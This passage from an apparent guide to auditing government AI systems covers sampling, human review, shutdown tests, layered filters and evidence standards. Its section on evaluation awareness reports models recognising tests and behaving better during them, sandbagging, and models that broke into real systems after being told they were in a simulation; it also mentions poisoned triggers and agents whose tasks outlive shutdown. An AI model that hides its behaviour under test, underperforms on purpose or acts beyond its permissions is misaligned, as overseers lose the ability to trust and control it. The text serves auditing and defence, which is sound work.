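Even if the nurses had skipped one day in nine (about 11%), a clean sample of 25 days would not be very surprising. If one of the 25 days has no signature, the upper limit on the share of skipped days rises to about 18%. To lower the limit to 5%, the auditor needs a sample of 59 days without an exception. Whether 11% is good enough depends on the hazard. It may be acceptable for a second check on infected wounds, but not for the only safeguard against a death.

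Random samples are also poor at finding one short failure. If the "chest pain" rule was off for 15 working days, a random sample of 25 days would miss all 15 about one time in five. The change log would show the failure immediately if the system records every change and the engineer can't edit the record.

The auditor also has to sample the right records. A log of messages that the rule moved to the urgent queue contains only its successes. To find urgent messages that the rule missed, the auditor needs a clinician to read a sample of the routine queue. A safeguard may also trigger without stopping anything, as GAO's covert test showed.

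A signature proves only that someone signed. Timestamps are better evidence of review, because a nurse who opened 200 messages in 90 seconds did not read them. To re-perform the control, the auditor could give a second nurse the same day's routine queue and compare the two nurses' findings. To check the rule, the auditor would send test messages through a separate copy of the system, including "chset pain", "pain in my chest" and the same complaint in Spanish.

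### Can a human reviewer see the error?

Agencies often rely on human review to catch what other safeguards miss. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. To test these conditions, an auditor can check whether the reviewer can spot errors, has time to look for them, has the authority to overrule the system, and ever uses it.

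Noticing an AI system's errors is harder than it sounds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python oversee an AI coding agent, each completing six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

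Participants missed the defect in 43 (61%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure of their decisions.

The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers caught only 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners caught about 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The sample was small, mostly young and working in a laboratory, so these rates don't carry over to an agency's reviewers. Still, participants' pattern of confidently missing defects is a good reason to test those reviewers.

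Two other results affect how to run such a test. Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Everyone got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of that drop is very uncertain with so few cases, but it suggests that an auditor who plants an obvious error just before a subtle one may be testing reviewers when they are most alert.

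Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group saw suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors, and its diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. OMB requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI, and an attendance list is poor evidence that they were assessed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, which would also give the agency results to show an auditor.

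The way a system presents its output can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, half of the six cases came with flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how reliable the advice was for that case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned screen for checking an agent's work helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. An agency that redesigns its review screen should measure how many errors people catch before and after the change.

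Some groups of reviewers also follow incorrect AI advice more often than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy did so, compared with 9.0% of the general public. Neither figure is a good estimate for nurses, so the clinic has to test its own nurses, as in the exercise with 40 deliberately mislabelled messages.

Even the best reviewer can't see some errors, because they appear only across many cases. The EU Policy Lab (2025) ran an experiment in which human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The staff were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI had been programmed for fairness. A loan officer reviewing one application can't tell that the system rejects women more often than similar men. Detecting that kind of error requires a different safeguard,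 such as a monthly comparison of rejection rates.

### Time, authority and the record of overruling

The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. In the EDPS's example of a traffic photograph, confirming that it shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. The auditor can time a few careful reviews, then compare those times with the timestamps of ordinary reviews.

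Slow reviews aren't necessarily good ones. In the coding experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but fixing the code may account for part of the difference. A very short review time is clearer evidence of an inadequate review, since nobody can judge a 20-page claim in 15 seconds.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes two measures for companies that use AI agents in their own research, and both would suit an agency. One is the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. The other is the time from an agent's action to a fix, split into three intervals: from the action to an automatic flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to the fix. If the clinic's tool mislabels a message at 9:00 a.m., a monitor flags it at 9:10,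 a nurse opens the flag at 1:10 p.m., and the patient gets a call five minutes later, then an extra nurse in the morning could save hours, while a faster monitor could save ten minutes at most.

Correcting the system should also be about as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. An auditor can sit at the reviewer's screen and try both accepting a suggestion and correcting one. If accepting takes one click but correcting takes a six-field form and a supervisor's signature, the agency should expect reviewers to leave errors uncorrected.

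Staff who are formally allowed to check or override an automated system may not be able to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers could override it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded the number issued.

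Neither problem would appear in a description of the software, so the auditor needs to see the reviewers' performance targets and privately interview people who have overruled the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a principle that reviewers measured on throughput should not be penalized in their careers for overriding the system. If reviewers must close 60 cases a day and each reversal takes half an hour, the target discourages reversals.

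Auditors should compare how often human reviewers overrule the system with how often the system is wrong. Suppose reviewers at a benefits agency reversed 12 of 1,000 flagged claims last month, and a specialist recheck of a random sample suggests that about 100 of the 1,000 flags were wrong. Even if all 12 reversals were right, the reviewers corrected only about 12% of the wrong flags. The specialists should also recheck the reversals, because a reviewer can overrule a correct flag.

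An appeal gives a human a second chance to correct the decision. Agencies may adapt an existing process for the appeals that OMB requires. An auditor can follow a sample of appeals from start to finish and check how long each took, whether the person who decided it could see more than the system's output, and whether the agency fixed the cause of any error. Appeals catch only the errors that people notice, and a patient whose message waited three days may never learn that software put it in the slow queue.

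### Using the off switch

An auditor can judge a shutdown procedure only if someone uses it to shut the system down. This test starts with a person deciding to stop a system that is still running, whereas a failover exercise tests what happens when a system fails by itself.

At the clinic, the auditor asks the manager on duty to switch the tool off on an ordinary Tuesday afternoon, with a spare nurse reading every message as it comes in. The first problem is that only two people have the password, and one of them is on leave. Within a minute of the tool being switched off, new messages stop getting labels. But the website's automatic reply is still running, and it is dangerous because it promises a call within the hour to anyone with an urgent problem, although the nurses are now reading messages in order of arrival.

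Agents need a more thorough test. An agent may have started tasks that continue after its main program stops, or scheduled some for later. Cancelling its passwords and access keys is usually safer than relying on the program to end everything it started. The auditor should then check the records system to confirm that it no longer receives requests from the agent. The auditor should run this test on a separate copy first, because an abrupt stop can leave a record half changed.

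Auditors can test an automatic fail-safe the same way, by creating the condition that should trigger it. The benefits agency planned to pay flagged claims provisionally once more than 100 were waiting. On a copy of the system, the auditor adds invented claims until 100 are waiting and checks that nothing happens, then adds one more and checks that payments start. The auditor also clears the queue to see whether normal review resumes. To test a rollback, the team restores the earlier version and runs an old set of test messages through it. The labels should match the ones that version originally gave.

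A human who must take over within seconds is a poor fail-safe. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators found that the driver's distraction had prevented timely action and that Uber's system did too little to ensure the driver was paying attention. An auditor would measure how long people take to respond after an hour of uneventful monitoring and compare that with the time they would have to prevent harm.

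OMB acknowledges that some safety mechanisms have to act without waiting for a person's approval. An agency that uses one must still decide who oversees it. Oversight of an automatic fire door or valve could mean regular tests and a review after each activation.

### Why layers can fail together

Organisations often defend a weak safeguard by pointing to the others behind it. For example, a public chatbot might have one filter on what users type and another on what the model answers. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, the two together let through 10% of 10%, or 1%.

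The formula that holds in every case is

share let through = P(first filter misses) × P(second filter misses, given that the first missed).

If two filters each stop 90% of harmful requests when used alone, as their vendors promised, then 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests get past the first. If those 100 are no harder for the second filter than any others, it stops 90 and 10 get through. If they are harder, it might stop only half, and 50 get through. If the same requests defeat both filters, all 100 get through. The combined miss rate can therefore be as high as 10%, the same as with one filter.

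To find out where a system falls in this range, the auditor has testers collect requests that get past the first filter and submit them to the second. If 30 of 100 also get past the second, the combined rate is about 3%. This is better evidence than multiplying two figures from separate tests, but it applies only to the requests tested.

Filters are likely to fail together if they have something in common, such as the same underlying model or testing done only in English. The traffic light in the second physicians' trial averaged ratings from three AI models of different families. That is a sensible precaution, but models from different companies can still make the same mistake, and the light would then be green for bad advice.

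Human reviewers aren't independent of the software either. In the coding experiment, participants' code had to pass the automatic check before they could hand it in, and code with a silent defect passed. Every task included the check, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have done better without it. But a pass plausibly made them less careful, so an agency that adds an automatic check should retest its reviewers afterwards.

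Layers of different kinds give better protection than layers of the same kind. A filter can only stop attacks it detects, but an agent without permission to send records can't send them, however cleverly someone words the request. Extra filters also add false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and either can block a request by itself, together they wrongly block up to 4%.

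### The UK institute's principles

AISI has tested the safeguards of several leading AI models, and its five-step process is among the few published methods for doing so. AISI's principles cover misuse safeguards, which it defines as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The principles do not cover protection against theft of the model.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer says what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the kinds of attacker it has in mind and its assumptions.
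2. **Write a plan.** It lists the safeguards in three groups. System safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include attacks by expert testers, runs against existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
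4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New ways round a safeguard can make last year's result worthless.
5. **Decide whether it is enough.** The developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification, and preferably shows it to outside reviewers.

Most of this process will be familiar to an auditor. The requirements serve as criteria, the plan is an inventory, and the evidence helps in judging whether the safeguards work. The main difference from an audit is that the developer makes the final decision about its own product. An auditor can start from the written justification, but would want to repeat some of the tests. The process also leaves out most of the clinic's hazards, because they involve no misuse.

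The principles set no minimum standard for how well a safeguard must work. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to set a threshold. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer uses that estimate to model how many people would give up rather than make that effort, and so how much risk remains. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, AISI suggests testing the parts separately and combining the results, but the combined result depends on whether the parts fail together. After release, the developer keeps assessing the safeguards, for instance by paying people who report new ways round them, and strengthens them or changes the deployment if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

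An agency could adopt the same idea without the risk model. The clinic could run 100 test emergencies through a copy of the system every month and agree in advance to switch off the live system if more than two end up in the routine queue. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises public bodies to keep reassessing their measures because they can become less effective, and describes a clear response plan as an important but often overlooked option.

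According to GovAI, there is no agreed standard for judging whether safeguards against biological misuse work, and current evaluations mostly examine the model itself, leaving out safeguards such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI also recommends reporting on each major deployment separately, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. A result for the public chatbot may therefore not apply to the same model accessed through an API.

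### Does publishing the results help attackers?

Developers and security staff often object that a public report on safeguards shows attackers how to get round them. They have a point, because printing the exact wording that defeated a filter helps attackers defeat it again until the agency fixes it, and perhaps afterwards if the fix is narrow.

Auditors usually restrict the full report, which includes the successful attacks and the settings that allowed them, to the people who have to fix the problems and those who oversee them. The public version gives the criteria, the scope and date of the tests, and the general result, and states that the auditor has left out sensitive details. AISI's principles allow for redacted public versions. techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, reported that the institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its test methods confidential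 to prevent manipulation.

An agency can restrict a report to hide an embarrassing failure as well as a dangerous one. A public version can usually include the clinic's lack of a safeguard against a faulty update, or the share of errors its reviewers corrected (12%), without helping an attacker much. The phrase that gets past the filter should appear only in the restricted version, at least until a retest shows that the fix also stops variations on it.

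## What counts as evidence

Auditors need evidence for any conclusion about harm, resilience or safeguards. The Yellow Book's rules on evidence for US government audits are in GAO's *Requirements*. These rules are part of the 2024 revision, which *Professional Standards Update No. 101* (Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner, 2026) still cited as current in July.

### Sufficient and appropriate

GAO requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is **sufficient** if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. **Appropriate** refers to its quality, which has three parts:

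- **Relevance.** The evidence has a logical connection with the question and matters to it. A penetration test of the clinic's website is not relevant to whether the tool misses heart attacks.
- **Validity.** The evidence represents what it is supposed to represent. Suppose the clinic reports that nurses answer urgent messages in 20 minutes on average, but the clock starts when a nurse opens the message. That figure is not a valid measure of how long patients wait.
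- **Reliability.** The results are consistent, and someone can verify them. If two analysts run the same query on the clinic's records and get different numbers of delayed messages, neither number is reliable yet.

A large volume of evidence doesn't make up for the lack of any one of these. Records of 50,000 correctly labelled messages in English are almost no evidence of how well the system labels messages in Spanish.

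The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends partly on the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, and stronger evidence can reduce that amount. An auditor can report that a system can fail after seeing one failure, but needs far more evidence to report that it can't.

When officials supply information, the auditor has to find out whether anyone checked it, and how. The auditor also has to check that data from a computer are complete and accurate, even after extracting the data personally. For example, a report on last year's emergencies might leave out every patient who wrote without logging in.

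Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. GAO explains that under the Yellow Book, auditors should then consider whether a weakness in the organisation caused the gap, and whether the gap itself could be the basis for a finding. If the clinic has no record of testing its tool, the auditor can't report how well the tool performed in tests, but can probably report that the clinic failed to document them.

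### Ranking the evidence

The table lists seven kinds of evidence that an AI audit is likely to use, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | Example at the clinic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An official's statement | The manager says that nurses check the routine queue daily | The manager may be mistaken or want a good result |
| A policy | The handbook requires the daily check | Staff may not follow it |
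| A vendor's certificate or report | The vendor reports that its tool misses 2% of emergencies | It may describe another version, configuration or group of patients |
| The organisation's own test record | The clinic tested the tool on 300 emergencies before launch | The testers may have left out runs that went badly |
| Logs | Timestamps show when nurses opened each message | They contain only what the system records, and someone may have edited them |
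| The auditor's re-performance | The auditor reruns the clinic's test and compares the results | It repeats any flaw in the design of the test |
| The auditor's own test | The auditor has clinicians write new emergencies and sends them to a copy of the tool | It usually covers few cases, over a short time |

GAO's guidance supports much of this order, although it doesn't rank the seven kinds of evidence. Evidence that auditors get by observing, inspecting or calculating something themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. Evidence from a knowledgeable and unbiased third party is generally more reliable than evidence from the management under audit. A vendor is a third party but not an unbiased one, so an independent laboratory's report would rank higher than the vendor's own.

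Which evidence is strongest also depends on the claim. Logs are better than the auditor's own test for showing whether nurses checked the queue all year, because the test covers only a day or two. If the logs show that the checks stopped in May, an interview may be the only way to learn why. GAO considers testimony more reliable when people can speak freely and have direct knowledge, so a private conversation with a nurse may be stronger evidence than the manager's signed statement.

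Evidence about how people built and run a system also differs from evidence about its results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that evaluators need both, because each alone is an incomplete signal of quality. For example, a clinic may get good results by luck despite careless procedures, or follow careful procedures and still have a tool that misses strokes. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The trials and interviews are early evidence that the method is usable, but they did not try to show that better processes cause better results.

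### Why a yes-or-no questionnaire is not enough

Many organisations assess their AI with questionnaires, which are cheap and make systems easy to compare. One of the most thorough is *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera et al., 2024), from Australia's national science agency. The researchers took 382 questions from five existing frameworks, including NIST's, and reduced them to 245 in 26 risk categories.

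Lee and colleagues themselves warn that yes-or-no questions "risk fostering a checkbox mentality", in which an organisation has the required documents and processes but of low quality. They say that answers need evidence and that questions need to cover quality too.

Suppose a questionnaire asks the clinic whether it has a way to switch off the tool. The manager honestly answers "yes", although only two people have the password and one is on leave. Under the Yellow Book, this answer is self-reported information, which ranks near the bottom as evidence, and recording it on an official form doesn't make it stronger.

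Adding up the answers also gives every gap the same weight, however serious it is. If the clinic answers "yes" to 19 of 20 questions about safeguards, it scores 95% whether the one "no" is for a missing signature on a training form or a missing safeguard against an update that labels every message "routine". Without that safeguard, every emergency could be left waiting.

An auditor can still use the question bank as a list of topics and, as with the Defense Department's questions, ask for figures and records instead of a "yes".

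### What access allows an auditor to learn

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, but this is often enough to prove that a system fails. The auditor can also get a good estimate of how often the system fails on a particular kind of input.

Black-box access is much weaker for ruling out failures. A poisoned model may behave normally until it receives a trigger the auditor never tries. The auditor also can't tell whether the test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the score, or whether other customers get a version with different safeguards.

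An auditor's access usually depends on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists full access as typical for a company's own teams, partial access for trusted third parties, and partial or full access for regulators. Outside researchers and users typically have only black-box access, but in ordinary use they may see failures that the company's tests never produced.

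Federal agencies often have no more access than any other customer. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that, under M-25-21, such an agency can query the service directly or give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back.

An agency gets better evidence by querying the service itself than by having the vendor run the test, because it sees the outputs directly. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust that the vendor used the right version and reported every result. The vendor also sees the questions and could train the next version on them.

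If the clinic has no choice, it can reduce these problems by sending the vendor 300 test emergencies and keeping another 100 secret. The contract could forbid the vendor from retaining the messages or training on them. Once the tool is running, the clinic could submit the secret 100, along with some of the original 300, and compare the labels with the vendor's report. If the live tool does much worse than reported, the report probably describes a different version or configuration, or the vendor has tuned the tool to the test.

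In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for giving auditors deeper access to the companies that develop the most capable models. Testing a model without its safeguards lets auditors estimate how much harm it could do if those safeguards failed. Examining its internal activity or retraining it lets them look for abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Incident reports, decision logs and interviews may show that a company's practice differs from its policy.

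Brundage and colleagues also describe how an accurate test of one component can lead to a wrong conclusion about a company. The auditor may examine the company's best-known product while a customised version with weaker safeguards is used elsewhere. Securing the public service offers little protection if someone can steal the model from the company's internal network and run it without the safeguards.

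An auditor at the clinic would probably learn more from access to the organisation than from access to the model's weights. For instance, the auditor could find out from the staff rota, but not from the weights, that the clinic had ended weekend shifts. Access to the weights becomes more important if the clinic buys an agent that can send patients' records, because the auditor then needs to know what the model would do if a safeguard failed. In either case, the agency should negotiate access before it signs the contract, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

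### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report "no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference by indicating how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The table paraphrases their example conclusions.

| Level | Typical time and access | What an auditor might say | What could still go unnoticed |
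|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and some internal information | In three weeks of querying the model, we saw no sign that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled prompting reveals; practice that differs from the documents; concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months or more; partial access to model internals, plus records and staff | We repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure this time | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
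| 3: high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | We can see every major training run, and the company's use of computing power leaves no room for a large hidden one | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

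At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models (general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

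One objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They reply that automation and reusable infrastructure could reduce these costs, and that a lower level may be enough where a wrong conclusion would do less damage. But they concede that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

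Few clinics could pay for even a level 1 audit alone, but clinics that use the same vendor's model could share one. If 40 clinics split the $300,000 to $600,000 cost, each would pay $7,500 to $15,000. The shared audit would not cover each clinic's settings or staff, so local auditors would still need to check those.

The other main objection is confidentiality, because auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues point to arrangements that companies already use in mergers, such as isolated "clean rooms" and small teams bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

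These replies are convincing for documents and interviews, since companies routinely show sensitive records to financial auditors, but less so for the models. One technical system that keeps both the model and the auditor's tests secret has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in production.

The proposal covers companies that develop frontier models, not those that only use them. But Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. This seems too strong for the clinic's tool, whose errors an auditor can measure directly. It is more plausible for an agent, which could do harm in many ways that a local test would miss. An agency reading a vendor's audit report can also use the levels to decide what to ask about the auditors' access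 and time.

### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors usually have better access than external auditors but less independence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Internal auditors can check a system more often than an outside firm could, and with less risk of leaks. But the company's success affects their careers, and they may have worked for years with the people whose work they examine.

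An external auditor can also have a conflict of interest. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may fear losing the next contract over an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but they think a higher limit may be necessary for AI because there are so few frontier companies. They also recommend finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the companies.

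An agency with both internal and external auditors can use internal staff for frequent checks and have the external auditors repeat a sample. If the external auditors get the same results on 30 randomly chosen checks, they have some reason to rely on the remaining checks. GAO's Yellow Book allows auditors to use other auditors' work, but requires evidence of those auditors' qualifications and independence. Auditors must also judge whether the scope, quality and timing of the earlier work suit the new audit. They should assess the independence of any specialist they use, which matters in AI because many of the experts who could test a model own shares in the company that made it.

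If the agency can afford only one auditor, the choice between internal and external depends on the main risk. An internal auditor is more likely to notice that nurses have stopped checking a queue, while an external auditor is better placed to report that the agency's director ignored a warning.

### Does the test measure the harm?

A test has **construct validity** if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called "medical safety" might mostly test a model's recall of facts from medical exams.

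For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, choosing questions because they were easy to get. For example, a maths exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on its questions doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

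Sampling error and unrepresentative questions could both mislead a clinic that compares tools by their benchmark scores. Suppose a vendor's tool scores 92% and a rival scores 90%, each on a separate random sample of 500 questions from the same benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to +5.5 percentage points, so the rival might be better. And if the questions come from a medical exam, each probably states the patient's age, history and symptoms clearly, while the clinic's patients write things like "feeling funny since breakfast".

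To check whether a benchmark is relevant to a clinic, an auditor can read 50 of the benchmark's questions alongside 50 real messages. Clinicians can then say whether someone who failed the benchmark questions would also be likely to harm the clinic's patients. The auditor should also check whether the score counts missed emergencies separately from false alarms.

People can also disagree about the standard itself. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair to Black defendants because its false positive rates differed between groups. The tool's developer replied that it was fair because its scores were equally well calibrated for different groups. More data would not have settled which measure mattered, so an auditor needs to define the harm before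 choosing the test.

### Does the model recognise the test?

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Before language models, Volkswagen created a similar problem by installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

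Signs that a model can detect testing already limit what testers can conclude from its behaviour. For the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic gave early versions of the model to Apollo Research, an outside tester. Apollo found no significant evidence of egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

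A model that mentions a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because it recognises the test. To find out whether it does, researchers need to change the model's awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. Anthropic tried this for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) by suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, which suggests that awareness had been making the model look better than it was. An auditor with black-box access could not run this experiment, which is a good argument for deeper access.

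Models can also underperform on purpose, which is called **sandbagging**. A model that does badly on a test for dangerous abilities may lack them or may be hiding them. Brundage and colleagues include investigations of sandbagging at level 2, where auditors can use information about the model's internals.

An auditor without that access can at least make the test more realistic. Old messages with the names removed are less likely to look like a test than invented ones. The auditor can also compare behaviour in tests with logs from actual use. If an agent asks permission before sending records in 99% of tests but in only 80% of similar real cases, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use, whether the cause is that it recognised the tests or something else.

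Treating a real system as a simulation is also dangerous. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations had been told they were in a simulation. Testers therefore shouldn't rely on a model to detect when its actions have real effects.

### Is the evidence out of date?

A test result describes one version of a system under particular conditions. OMB's 2024 memorandum M-24-10, which M-25-21 replaced, usefully defined a **significant modification** as an update to the AI, or a change in how or where people use it, that meaningfully alters its effect on rights or safety, for instance by making earlier evaluations misleading. By this definition, a clinic could make a significant modification without changing the software, for example by using an AI tool for children after testing it only on adults.

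Conclusions about models tend to go out of date first. Gomez and colleagues rate the loss of assurance as high for tests of a model, medium for checks on surrounding systems such as access controls and logs, and low for reviews of governance. An annual review may be enough to confirm who has the authority to switch off a tool, but a year-old attack test probably provides little assurance.

A vendor may replace the model behind a service, adjust its hidden instructions or change a filter without the customer's knowledge, while keeping the same product name. The contract can require notice of changes or let the customer stay on a fixed version, but the auditor still needs a way to check whether the system has changed.

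The clinic could send the same 200 test messages to a copy of the service every week and compare the labels with last week's. If an update changes 1% of labels at random, the chance that at least one of the 200 changes is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The set should contain many emergencies, because an update could affect only those. If the tool sometimes gives the same message different labels even without an update, the clinic first has to measure that variation. The clinic should also replace some of the messages from time to time, in case the vendor tunes the tool to them.

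The table suggests what should trigger a new test.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or an unexplained change in the weekly labels | Missed emergencies, false alarms and resistance to attack |
| A change to the instructions, filters, tools or permissions | The hazards that the changed part affects, and attacks on the whole system |
| New patients, languages or purposes | Performance for each new group or purpose |
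| Fewer staff or different opening hours | Overload, human review and the automatic reply |
| An incident, or a new method of attack | The safeguard that failed or might fail, including variations on the attack |
| No known change for a fixed period | A sample of the earlier tests |

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change materially. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should count. Retesting after every small edit would be expensive and might discourage staff from making useful fixes. The clinic could agree in advance that any change to the model triggers a full test, while a change to the wording of a menu needs only a note in the file.

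### No evidence of harm, or evidence of no harm?

The statement "We have no evidence that the system causes harm" is informative only if someone has examined the system in a way that would probably have found any harm, because the statement is also true of every system that nobody has examined.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a certain dangerous flaw. Let *d* be the probability that a test finds the flaw if it exists, and assume that the test never reports a flaw that isn't there. After a clean result, the probability of a flaw is

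0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8].

| Chance that the test finds an existing flaw | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% (no real test) | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 1% |

A clean result from the weakest real test in the table barely changes the auditor's view, but a clean result from the strongest is good evidence that the flaw is absent. All three threats to test evidence can reduce *d*. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the model recognises the strongest test and hides the flaw throughout, *d* falls from 95% to 47.5%, and the probability of a flaw after a clean result rises from 1% to about 12%.

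Auditors will rarely know *d*, but they can estimate it by planting faults. At the clinic, an engineer could prepare 20 copies of the tool, each with a different fault that makes it miss some emergencies, and give them to the test team along with several sound copies. If the team finds 12 of the 20 faults, *d* is roughly 60% for faults like those, and probably lower for faults the engineer didn't think of.

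## Reaching a finding: a worked example

In this invented example, an auditor examines an AI assistant at a large federal clinic. Patients send it 40,000 messages a month, which it sorts into urgent and routine queues. About 2%, or 800 a month, are truly urgent. Nurses answer the urgent queue within an hour. They are also supposed to read everything in the routine queue within 24 hours, in case the assistant has missed an urgent message.

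The clinic treats the assistant as high-impact because OMB presumes that AI used to assess patients' risk is high-impact. The impact assessment allows no more than six urgent messages a month to wait unread for over 24 hours. Without this limit, the auditor would have to decide how much harm is too much.

### How many urgent messages does it miss?

To build a test, clinicians read 15,000 messages chosen at random from the year before the launch and agreed that 300 were urgent. The clinic ran those 300 through the current version of the assistant, which marked six as routine, a miss rate of 2%. The auditor reran the test and got the same result.

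The 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. With 800 urgent messages a month, the best estimate is 16 misses a month, with a range of roughly 6 to 34.

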